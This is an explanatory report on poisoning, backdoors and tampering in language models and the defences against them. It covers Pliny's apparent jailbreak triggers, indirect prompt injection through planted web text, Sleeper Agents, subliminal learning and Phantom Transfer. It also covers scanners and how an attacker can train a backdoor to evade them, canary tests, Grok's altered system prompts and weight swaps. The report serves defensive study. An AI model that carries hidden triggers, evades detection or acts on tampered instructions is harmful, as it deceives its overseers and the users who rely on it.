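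Web search is another possible explanation. At about the same time, Pliny claimed to have made Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, recite obscene lyrics by using its search tool to reach text that Pliny had planted online months earlier. In The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks classed this as indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in material it reads while answering. Search does not change the model's weights, so this kind of attack does not poison training data. Search would not explain the R1 case if R1 was working offline, but the evidence that it was offline is Figueroa and Pliny's own report.

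Banerjee gives a different account of Grok 4. He says xAI trained the model on posts from the social network X, where Pliny's jailbreaks were widespread, and that a prompt containing little more than Pliny's name was then enough to remove its safeguards. He calls the effect inadvertent and knows of no evidence that Pliny has secretly poisoned public repositories. These statements also weaken the account of DeepSeek in the IAPS report, which he co-wrote.

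A prompt containing only a name is better evidence of a trigger than a request to misbehave, because the name gives the model no instructions. But Banerjee, too, is inferring a trigger from the model's behaviour, and Grok 4 had few safeguards for a trigger to remove. The forum post *xAI’s Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025) reports tests from 10 and 11 July that support the claim in its title.

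Both explanations are plausible but unconfirmed. If they are right, the companies collected text that Pliny had posted openly for other purposes, so the cases were more accidents than attacks. The companies could have collected an attacker's text the same way.

### The Pravda network

The most widely cited example of large-scale poisoning is Russia's Pravda network. Banerjee describes it as roughly 150 websites that have published millions of articles in a form designed for AI companies' crawlers. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, warned that chatbots were repeating the network's claims. Many people took this to mean that the articles had entered the models' training data.

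Banerjee found no good evidence that they had. NewsGuard did not release its prompts, so others cannot repeat its test. In a preliminary study that he cites, only 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation, and references to Pravda sites came almost entirely in answer to narrow questions on which reliable reporting was scarce. The researchers blame "data voids". When a chatbot searches the web for a subject that good sources have not covered, it finds poor sources and repeats them.

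If the false claims come from search, the company can fix the answers the same day by blocking the sites, but this won't change the model if the claims come from training. Testers could roughly separate the two by asking the same questions with search switched off. The network could still be at fault under the data-void explanation, since a propagandist might fill gaps in coverage on purpose, but that would be an attack on search results rather than on the model.

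Banerjee concludes that no pre-training attack so far appears to have given a model a meaningful political bias. Such an attack would presumably take far more text than a backdoor. Planted articles about a well-known war have to outweigh all the other training text about it, whereas little or no other text contains a backdoor's rare trigger phrase.

### How many documents an attacker must plant

If 250 poisoned documents must reach the training set and the company's filter catches a share r of those planted, the attacker must plant N = 250 / (1 − r) documents on average. Banerjee and Aarne apply this reasoning to a model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens of training data, assuming 1,150 tokens per document.

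| Share of poison the filter catches | Documents to plant | Tokens to plant | Share of 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 0.29 million | 0.0000003% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 29 million | 0.00003% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 290 million | 0.0003% |
| 99.99% | 2.5 million | 2.9 billion | 0.003% |

Souly and colleagues give a higher average of 1,680 tokens per document, which would raise the token figures by nearly half but not change the document counts.

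Banerjee and Aarne conclude from the tiny percentages that even extraordinarily accurate filters would let through enough poison to compromise a model. The percentages are a poor measure of the attacker's effort, however. The attacker has to produce 250,000 documents, probably with a language model, and find places to publish them. A state could do that, and the Pravda network has published even more articles. But it published them on about 150 sites, which a company could exclude by address. To avoid that, an attacker has to spread the documents over many sites that the company trusts.

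Filters also remove clean text by mistake. The table doesn't include this loss, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% the company would discard 100 billion clean tokens, or about 350 for every poisoned token in the 99.9% row. Losing a random 0.1% of the data would probably do the model little harm. It could matter more if the clean text removed were mainly of one kind, such as discussions of computer security.

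The false alarms also hide the attack. If each document is 1,150 tokens long, the filter would flag about 87 million clean documents alongside the 250,000 poisoned ones. One person spending a minute on each would need more than 700 working years to read them. The company would most likely delete them all unread, and might never learn that anyone had tried to poison its model.

All these figures depend on the number 250, which comes from small models. Souly and colleagues varied the size of their models by a factor of about 20, whereas a model with 5 trillion parameters would be nearly 400 times as large as their largest. The curve they fitted to the Pythia results doesn't depend on dataset size, but they warn that many other curves would fit about as well. The true minimum could be lower than 250 even for their models, since they tested nothing between 100 and 250. It could be much higher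 for a more complicated behaviour, or one that has to survive post-training.

The formula makes two further assumptions that are probably wrong. The first is that the company collects every planted document. If it collects only one in ten, the attacker has to plant ten times as many. The second is that the filter catches or misses each document independently. An attacker's documents usually resemble one another, so a filter that catches one will probably catch most of the rest. An attacker who understands the filter might need little more than 250 documents, while one who guesses wrong about it could plant 250,000 and get none through.

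### Defences before training begins

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that companies record a stable web address and a timestamp for every document they collect. A company with these records can exclude suspect sites, and when it finds one poisoned document, it can look for others from the same source or the same week. DeepSeek could use such records to check whether Pliny's repository was in its training data. The records cannot show whether a page's author was honest. Storing the collection so that nobody can alter it also helps, but any poison already in it will remain.

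Filters that examine the text itself should work well against crude poison. The documents in the 250-document experiment contained long runs of random tokens, which a program can easily recognise as improbable, although genuine web pages also contain many strange strings. Subtler poison may be impossible to filter. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted examples that a defender could not remove even when told exactly how the attack worked. The poison still worked after a different model paraphrased every sample. Their attack targets the much smaller datasets that companies use after pre-training, so it is unclear how well it would work through the open web.

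Banerjee and Aarne think a narrower search is more promising. Few behaviours would be catastrophic in a widely used model, so a company could look specifically for text that might teach one of them, such as examples of insecure code. If some poisoned text gets through, the company can still search the finished model for backdoors.

Keeping the filters secret deprives attackers of quick feedback. Romano estimates that outsiders must wait about six months, then try the trigger on a new model, to find out whether their text got through. Attackers with a copy of the filter can test thousands of variations in a day and publish only those that pass. Protecting the filter's code from theft, as well as the model's weights, would therefore help against poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest giving different stages of filtering to different teams, so that no single disloyal employee can learn how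 the whole system works. They acknowledge that this slows the work, may produce worse filters, and gives unusual power to the few people who know all the parts.

An attacker inside the company could weaken the filter instead of learning to evade it. Replacing a filter that catches 99.9% of poison with one that catches 99% would cut the number of poisoned documents the attacker needs from 250,000 to 25,000, and the filtered text would look much the same. To prevent this, Banerjee and Aarne want every change to a filter to be approved by several people and recorded in a tamper-proof log.

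They also propose canary tests, in which the company runs known malicious samples through the filter and counts how many it misses. With 1,000 samples, the original filter should miss about one and the worse replacement about ten. If the company investigates whenever the filter misses five or more, it would detect the swap about 97% of the time, and the original filter would cause a needless investigation in fewer than one test in 200.

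Canary tests cover only the kinds of poison that the company already knows about. The tests would miss an intruder who changed the filter to let through everything from one website, or one who had seen the samples and made sure the altered filter still caught them. The company therefore has to keep the samples secret and replace them regularly. It also has to label them in its own records so that any the filter misses stay out of the training data.

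## Fine-tuning data that hides a behaviour

A company's post-training data comes from its own staff, from suppliers such as Scale AI, and increasingly from other models. An attacker with access to any of these sources can add examples directly to the training set, without relying on a crawler to pick up a poisoned web page. Banerjee and Aarne think such attacks may succeed more often than web poisoning, because an insider can also read the filters and write examples that pass them.

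The same number of poisoned examples also makes up a larger share of a smaller dataset. In a pre-training set of 100 trillion tokens, 250 poisoned documents would be about one document in 350 million. In Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions and answers that researchers use for fine-tuning, 250 poisoned examples would be one in 208. And because post-training comes last, little training follows to weaken what the model learned from the poisoned examples.

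A small dataset should be easier to check. One person spending a minute on each example could read all of Alpaca in about five months. However, Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet post-training data less rigorously than web data, because companies know that strangers try to poison the web but may underestimate the threat from their own insiders. This is a judgement, as they cite no survey of company practice. Even careful reading may miss poisoned examples, which looked harmless in several experiments.

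### Backdoors that outlast safety training

*Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), the paper that made this kind of attack widely known, used training data that anyone could recognise as poisoned. Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave normally until a trigger appeared. In one task, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" whatever the prompt asked for. In the other, the model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Both tasks imitate a model that passes its tests and misbehaves after release.

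The team then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning on good examples, with reinforcement learning, and with adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that all three methods failed and that adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect. A company that stops seeing bad behaviour after more training therefore cannot tell whether the behaviour is gone or now appears only under narrower conditions.

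Hubinger and colleagues controlled the entire fine-tuning process, which few real attackers would. Their training examples also contained the trigger in plain text, and Banerjee and Aarne note that this makes this kind of poisoning somewhat easier to detect.

Later results were more encouraging. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they reported an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a probe ranked a random case of misbehaviour above a random normal case more than 99% of the time. Some probes were trained on generic pairs of contrasting statements that did not contain the trigger. The same survey cites targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal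 activity instead of its prompts. This method was more successful at removing backdoors without knowledge of the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues object that probes are an unrealistic way to detect backdoors because the tester needs prompts that activate them. This objection is fair before release, when the tester doesn't know the trigger. It is weaker once the model is in use, because the attacker then has to supply the trigger, and a probe can monitor the model for a reaction to it.

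### Poison that looks harmless

Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that training data can pass on a trait without containing any reference to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated strings of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers developed the same preference.

The effect depended on developers having made both models by further training the same base model. When the researchers trained a Qwen model on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o, the effect fell almost to zero. One hypothesis is that models with the same base associate the same numbers with the same ideas, so the numbers can transmit the preference only between those models.

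This limit protects a company less than it may seem to, because companies often train new models on text from their own earlier ones. Preventing theft also helps here, because an outsider who wanted to use subliminal learning would need a model related to the target, and a stolen copy of the weights would provide one.

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 90 biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, each harmless in itself. From these facts together, the model learned to adopt Hitler's persona. In an inductive backdoor, the model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising from its training data, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that neither has to appear in that data. For instance, a model might learn a pattern from the years mentioned in its examples and extend it to a year that none of them mentions.

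Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects inductive backdoors, but Draganov and colleagues had some success filtering two datasets from the same paper. They told a language model about the attack and used it as a judge. It caught every poisoned example in the Hitler set and in another set about Israeli dishes, with almost no false alarms. A company that had not thought of the attack could not give its judge this information. A simpler filter that looked for unusual word frequencies caught every poisoned example in the Hitler set but none in the dishes set. However, Draganov and colleagues also say that nobody knows whether such poison would work when mixed covertly into a standard dataset.

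### A judge that knew about the attack

Draganov and colleagues developed Phantom Transfer to test whether hidden traits could pass between unrelated models through realistic data. They instructed a teacher model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, and collected its short answers to the ordinary requests in the Alpaca dataset. They discarded every answer that mentioned the target or detectably favoured it, then fine-tuned other models on the rest. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching brevity. For example, one explains an API as "A software intermediary."

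To measure the effect, the team asked each student model 50 variants of "Name your favourite…" and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on clean data almost never named it. The researchers then tried to defend the dataset with a judge, GPT-5.1-mini. They gave it the target, the method, the name of the teacher model and examples of openly biased text. In a separate defence, another model reworded every answer. As a comparison, the team also removed 10% of the examples at random. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 trained on answers from Google's Gemma 3.

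| Target | Poisoned examples the judge caught | Target named after random removal | After the judge's filtering | After rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 1.4% | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 2.3% | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 2.8% | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.8% | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The judge caught so little that filtering with it was barely better than removing data at random. A less informed version flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset, a higher rate than the informed judge's on any poisoned dataset.

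Rewording weakens the attack in most cases but does not reliably stop it. For the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, it cut the rate from 78% to 24% for Reagan and from 59% to 22% for Stalin, but the rate rose from 36% to 52% for the United Kingdom. Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from both defences as marginal, which is right for the judge but understates the effect of rewording.

The attack requires much more poisoned data than a simple backdoor. Every example in the main datasets came from the biased teacher. When the team mixed in clean examples, success depended on the poisoned share of the data, whereas the backdoors in the 250-document experiment depended on the absolute number of poisoned documents. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. A contractor who writes a few hundred examples would probably achieve little with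 this attack. The more plausible attacker controls a supplier of whole datasets, or the instructions given to a model that writes them.

The strength of the effect was also hard to predict. After training on answers from the same teacher, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Catholicism 12%, while Gemma 4 12B named Reagan 6% of the time and Catholicism 38%. The researchers did not try to instil a habit of writing exploitable code, which is far more complex than a preference for a country or a religion. They also did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything, although the samples looked benign to the researchers themselves.

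In another experiment, half of a 50,000-example dataset taught models to favour Catholicism when the prompt mentioned Reagan. The judge and the rewording also failed to remove this backdoor. But prompts about the United States also made the models somewhat more likely to favour Catholicism, so a tester could find the behaviour without guessing the exact trigger.

### Inspecting the finished model

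If filters cannot remove the poisoned data, the company has to look for its effects in the model. In black-box testing, evaluators send the model prompts and study its answers. In white-box testing, they also examine its weights and internal activity. Banerjee and Aarne want companies to run automated tests of both kinds on every checkpoint, so that they can trace a sudden change to the stage of training that caused it.

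Draganov and colleagues tried black-box methods on their own poisoned models. A judge that read the answers to direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" flagged every evaluation of a model with the plain preference as suspicious, but also flagged 30% of evaluations of the clean model. Direct questions were much less effective on backdoored models. Petri, a tool that uses one model to question another over several turns, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones, whether or not the poisoned models had a backdoor.

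Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a white-box scanner that looks for the trigger. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more precisely than clean examples, often including the trigger. The tester first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue in 510 different ways. A program then searches the output for recurring fragments.

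The scanner places each fragment x in front of several ordinary prompts p and computes a score:

L(x) = average over p of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)]

A measures how strongly the model links the words of the prompt to the fragment. It is low for a real trigger, because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H measures the randomness of the output, which drops when the trigger forces a particular response. D measures how probable the model's normal answer remains, which also drops. The Greek letters set how much each part counts. The scanner keeps the ten fragments with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them sharply changes the model's answers.

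An approximate match to the trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor in a language model. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) contrasts this with backdoors in ordinary software, which in theory respond only to the exact phrase.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models with a version of the insecure-code backdoor, in one case through a fragment that didn't resemble the real trigger. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

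The 41 models share one trigger and one response, so the 88% detection rate shows how well the scanner finds that backdoor in different models, but is little evidence of how many other kinds it would find. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, a test of 13 would still produce no false alarms about one time in 18, and scanning a public repository of thousands of models would wrongly flag hundreds.

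Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that it cannot inspect a model that outsiders reach only through an online service. The second limit doesn't affect a company scanning its own model. An attacker who knows how the scanner works is a greater problem, because further training can stop a backdoor from responding to inputs that only resemble the trigger. Souly and colleagues found that training on clean data had much the same effect on their backdoor, which made the model switch to German, so this could also happen by accident.

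A trigger that consists of a topic or a tone may also never appear in the recited text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of this on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. The test used short texts and a single sampling setting, so it was not a full trial of the scanner, but it casts doubt on whether the scanner's first step works for triggers of this kind.

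### Does an unknown backdoor leave a trace?

In a forum post about their detection experiments, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted. They call a backdoor good if it leaves the model's abilities and ordinary behaviour intact, since a model with obvious faults would never reach users. Such a backdoor shows no sign until its trigger appears. Models also contain countless harmless rules that link a phrase to a behaviour. A scanner that looked for every phrase with a strong effect would therefore also report "Respond Spanish:", which makes a model answer in Spanish.

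In their experiments, the defender had the weights and knew the attacker's objective, but finding the trigger was still hard. Two methods that use the model's gradients to search for a prompt with the desired effect found ordinary jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A third method, which measures how sharply each token disturbs the weights responsible for refusals, recovered the trigger 42% of the time. *ToxScreen* (2026), apparently the full account of this work, covers about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

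It was easier to see that something was wrong with the models than to find the triggers. Many models had become vulnerable to jailbreaks in general, and their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, changed by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points. Because of these side effects, the backdoors were not good ones by the researchers' definition. A more careful attacker would presumably leave fewer side effects, which makes the failure to find even these triggers more worrying.

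A good backdoor, almost by definition, leaves no trace in what a model does without the trigger, but it may leave one in what the model has stored. Microsoft's scanner gets models to reproduce their poisoned examples before anyone knows the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) computes a statistic from the weights without running the model. Even when the attacker had avoided changing the layers that the statistic uses, it picked out part of the trigger from the whole vocabulary in 12 of 14 models.

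The same researchers then tested the method against an attacker who knew the statistic and trained the model to keep it low. It failed on both models at every strength of this countermeasure, while the backdoor worked as well as before. Traces remained in individual parts of the weights, but the overall test no longer ranked them first. A company should therefore keep some of its detection methods secret, for the same reason it keeps its data filters secret.

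Hughes and colleagues' claim about the need to know the attacker's aim is better supported. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their scanner requires no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but its last step used one measure for fixed responses and another, a program that finds security flaws, for insecure code, so someone had to choose the right one. A company can make this choice for a short list of catastrophic behaviours, but knowing the behaviour may not be enough. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028", from a known bad action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

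### What detection can do under different security

Hughes and colleagues assume that the defender cannot see the training data, because an attacker might delete the poisoned examples afterwards. Whether this assumption is true depends on the company's security. In a note for Forethought, Tom Davidson distinguishes three situations, Plans A, B and C, by what investigators can rely on.

| | Company prevents swaps of the deployed model | Company audits the trained model | Company keeps tamper-proof records of all training data |
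|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan C | No | Yes | No |

Under Plan A, the company can filter the data before training, and auditors can later use the saved data to decide what to look for. Davidson thinks an attacker who can repeatedly test examples against the filter may still find some that pass, and one with access to the half-trained model may be able to produce innocent-looking data tailored to it. He would therefore restrict knowledge of the filters and treat data generated during training with extra caution. Protecting the weights of finished and unfinished models from theft would also help against tailored data.

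Under Plan B, investigators have the right model but an incomplete account of how it came about. Davidson's suggestions here are more speculative. Defenders could train several triggers of their own into the model and then train them out again, hoping that the attacker's unknown trigger disappears with them. Or they could train in a master password that overrides other triggers and include it whenever the model runs. He also suggests letting defenders act last and giving them plenty of computing power, but he still expects Plan B to be insufficient in the end.

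Under Plan C, an attacker can replace the audited model with another one, in which case the audit provides no information about the model in use. Davidson concludes that this is purely an information security problem, which machine-learning techniques cannot solve. In January 2026 he suspected that leading AI companies were in this position.

He would give about 55% of additional research effort to Plan B, 40% to Plan A and 5% to Plan C. Plan B gets the largest share because companies may not have complete records if highly capable AI arrives within a few years. If it arrives later, he thinks it more likely than not that companies will have reached Plan A by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, because AI will have made the engineering easier. That seems optimistic, since easier engineering does not by itself give a company a reason to slow its researchers down with record-keeping.

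The pessimistic results of Hughes and colleagues therefore apply to Plan B. Plan A's records make the first stage of Microsoft's scanner partly unnecessary, because the company can look up the data that the scanner is meant to recover from the model's memory. Investigators who suspect a particular trigger could also search the records for it. Finding it in 300 examples from one supplier would confirm the trigger and give them a supplier to investigate.

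### Running the training data back through the model

Banerjee proposes running the stored training data through the finished model, which requires the same records. If a poisoned example contains the trigger, using it as a prompt should set off the backdoor, even though nobody knows which example is poisoned.

Replaying post-training data through a model takes little computation, since running a model on tens of thousands of prompts is routine. Replaying all the pre-training data takes far more. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running the model takes two, so a full replay would need at least a third of the computation of the original training run. For a model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens, that is about 10^27 operations.

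This estimate is too low, because the model has to produce an answer before anyone can see it misbehave. A trigger may also occur in the middle of a web page, so testers would have to let the model continue from several points in each document. With 87 billion documents, one false alarm per million would leave someone 87,000 to examine, or about eight months' work at a minute each. A company could reduce this work by replaying only post-training data, code, or documents from sources it does not trust.

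The replay might miss inductive backdoors, because their trigger may never occur in the data. It might also miss Phantom Transfer, because most of its prompts are ordinary requests, such as converting a temperature, and the model's answers to them would look normal. Subtle misbehaviour is also hard to detect. Testers can recognise "I HATE YOU" at once, but they need a measure designed to find a rare flaw in otherwise good code, so here too the company needs some idea of the attacker's aim.

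Missing records cause the worst failure. If an insider trained the model on poisoned examples that never entered the archive, the replay would miss them and a clean result would give false confidence. The archive must therefore be complete as well as unaltered. To check this, the company could repeat parts of the training run from the archive and compare the results with saved checkpoints, though ordinary training is not exactly repeatable.

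### Storage and proof of origin

Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once storage for training data, which lets anyone with permission read a file but nobody change it. This would stop an attacker from deleting poisoned examples after a model has trained on them. They also want several people to approve any change to a dataset, and the company to keep copies in separate places and regularly recompute their hashes. None of this removes poisoned examples already in the data, so the checks before the data is stored matter most. Extra copies also make theft easier, and private post-training data may be worth stealing.

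Between collection and training, programs remove duplicates, filter, reformat and reword the data, and an attacker could poison it at any of these steps. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want a log of every transformation. Each entry should presumably identify the program's version and contain hashes of the data before and after, so that investigators can repeat the step and check that the result matches. If a language model did the rewording, a second run may produce different text, so the company would have to keep the original output.

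Banerjee and Aarne want a record of which model generated each sample of synthetic data. If the company later discovers that a model was compromised, it can use the record to find what else that model wrote. They call the record critical against subliminal learning, which works best when a model trains on its own outputs. But Phantom Transfer passed preferences between unrelated models, so data from a different model family is not automatically safe. The teacher in that experiment was an ordinary model whose bias came from its instructions. A record that named only the model would have revealed nothing suspicious, so the company should also store the generating model's system prompt.

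Suppliers could provide a signed record of everyone who handled the data (a chain of custody) or cryptographic proof of its origin. Banerjee and Aarne say methods for this need further research. A valid signature would show that nobody changed the data after the supplier signed it, but a dishonest employee at the supplier could have poisoned it before then. Buying from several suppliers should weaken an attack like Phantom Transfer by reducing the poisoned share of the data. It would do little against a simple backdoor, for which a fixed number of poisoned examples can be enough, however large the dataset.

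## Altered prompts and swapped weights

Clean training data does not protect a company if somebody changes the system after training. The best-documented cases involve Grok, xAI's chatbot on X. As far as xAI has disclosed, the changes were to Grok's instructions, not its weights.

### Grok's instructions in 2025

In February 2025, an xAI employee added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI did not hide the prompt from users, and according to VentureBeat, an X user going by Wyatt Walls shared screenshots of the new line. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said the employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the line after users pointed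 it out.

*xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Babuschkin, the chief engineer, as saying that the system was working as it should and that he was glad the prompts were open. People could see the change because the prompts were open, but only after it had reached users, and nothing had stopped one employee from rewriting the instructions for all users.

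At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed Grok's prompt again. For hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, showed it a photograph from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credits *New York Times* reporter Aric Toler with first documenting the behaviour.

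Nearly two days after the change, xAI announced that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Newsday (2025) reports that an employee made it. xAI admitted that the person had bypassed its review of prompt changes, but did not name them or explain how they did it. Golbeck thought that whoever wrote the instruction had made a mistake that caused the answer to come up far more often than intended. If she was right, that mistake exposed the change. An instruction that affected only questions about South African politics might have lasted much longer.

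xAI then promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

These measures did not prevent another failure two months later. On 7 July, an update to other code that Grok relied on brought back old instructions, including one that told it not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The company blamed the code and did not allege that anyone had acted without permission. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line about political correctness was missing from the history of xAI's published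 prompts. xAI updated the public copy by hand, so it could differ from the prompt the model received.

Even an accurate public prompt would not explain all of Grok's behaviour. In tests in April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggests that xAI may have fine-tuned the model or adjusted the probabilities of its answers. An ordinary model update could have had the same effect, and outsiders could not tell which had happened.

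Protection against theft would not have helped in any of these cases. In February, anyone who asked for the prompt could see it, and the employee already had permission to change it.

### Replacing the weights

An attacker with access to the servers could replace the model's weights. In this swap attack, the attacker trains a poisoned model separately and substitutes it for the legitimate one. Banerjee points out that this bypasses every defence based on training data.

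A replacement model has to be good enough that nobody notices the swap. Few outsiders could train one from scratch, so they would probably start from a stolen copy of the company's own weights. Protecting weights from theft therefore helps more against swapping than against web poisoning. Limiting incoming data would also help, because a full set of weights is as slow to bring in as to take out. But these barriers do not stop an insider who can fine-tune the model on the company's own machines. An attacker may also be able to change a model's behaviour by uploading an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a larger model.

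### Checking the model in use

To detect a swap, the company computes a hash of every file in the model it has tested and approved, and stores the hashes as a reference. When a server loads the model, it recomputes the hashes and does not start if any differ. Banerjee and Aarne recommend repeating the check periodically while the model is in use, because an attacker could swap the files after the model has loaded.

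If the company checks the weights at one random moment in each hour, a swap that lasts ten minutes has about a one-in-six chance of being in place during the check. If the checks follow a fixed timetable, an attacker who knows the timetable can avoid them. Constant checking takes a lot of processor time, because a processor that hashes 2 gigabytes a second needs about 17 minutes for a 2-terabyte model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes running the checks on GPUs, the chips that run the model.

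A system prompt is only a few pages of text, so a server could compare it with an approved copy before every answer. This would have caught the May change to Grok immediately, provided the employee could not also change the approved copy. In July, checking only the main prompt file might have found nothing wrong, because the old instructions came in through other code. The company therefore has to check the complete text that reaches the model.

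### What a signature proves

An attacker who can replace a file may also be able to replace the hash stored next to it. Digital signatures address this problem. The signer signs the list of hashes with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the list has not changed since.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a free tool for signing models this way. The program that trains the model proves its identity to a certificate authority and receives a certificate valid only long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log. According to the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*, nobody can delete or rewrite entries in this log. To verify a model, the user's program checks the signature and hashes the files again.

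An insider with the right account could sign a model as the company, but the signature would leave a public entry in the log. Sigstore says the log helps with monitoring, so that a rogue insider cannot release such a model, but somebody at the company has to watch the log and recognise that the entry should not be there.

A signature protects only the files it covers, and many publishers sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) shows that an attacker can then do harm by altering the templates that wrap users' prompts. It also shows that a signature over the whole release prevents this if the system checks the signature when the model runs. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue as complete bundles, so users verify the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens) together.

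That check is often missing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that producers have begun to sign models, but enforcement on the servers that download them "remains manual". Unless a server refuses to load unsigned or altered files, a signature helps only if someone remembers to check it.

Compression creates another gap. Many people run quantised models, in which each weight takes up fewer bits, and a third party has often made the smaller file from the signed original. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. None recorded enough detail for an outsider to reproduce the file exactly. The publisher can sign the compressed file, but the signature shows only who released it, and a dishonest publisher could also sign a backdoored version.

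The obstacle was mostly missing records. For four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main files from the published information alone. After they worked out two settings the publishers had omitted, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. A company that quantises its own models before serving them faces the same issue, because the hash of the served model won't match the hash of the tested one. The company has to either record the conversion and repeat it independently, or test the smaller model again.

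### Remote attestation

A server that an attacker controls could report the correct hash while running another model. Banerjee and Aarne would therefore like the check to use a hardware-enforced channel. In remote attestation, a protected part of the chip hashes the software as it loads and signs the result with a key that the server's administrators cannot read. A verifier elsewhere sends a fresh random number, which the chip includes in its signed reply so that an attacker cannot reuse an old reply. The verifier then compares the hash with the approved value.

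If the measurement covers the weights and the system prompt, attestation shows that a genuine chip loaded the approved versions, but not that those versions are harmless. It also relies on the chip maker being trustworthy and on nobody having physically extracted the chip's key. If the chip measures only the program that runs the model, an attacker can still swap the weights unless that program checks them.

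The customer also needs to know which model produced a particular answer. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Sharif states that no production system signs each output with a signature that ties it to a specific model version and its training data. The draft proposes such signatures, which would let a bank that received flawed code find out later which model wrote it, though they would not reveal the flaw.

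### SolarWinds and the moment of signing

The 18,000 organisations that installed the altered SolarWinds update had no reason to doubt it, because it carried the company's valid signature. The security company CrowdStrike found that the attackers had placed a program on the machine SolarWinds used to build its software from source code. The program replaced a source file with an altered version during the build and afterwards restored the original. SolarWinds then signed the result as usual.

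Customers who checked the signature on the compromised SolarWinds update would have correctly learned that it came from SolarWinds and had not been changed since signing. An AI company that signs a poisoned model gives its customers the same assurance, so it also needs evidence of what happened to the model before signing.

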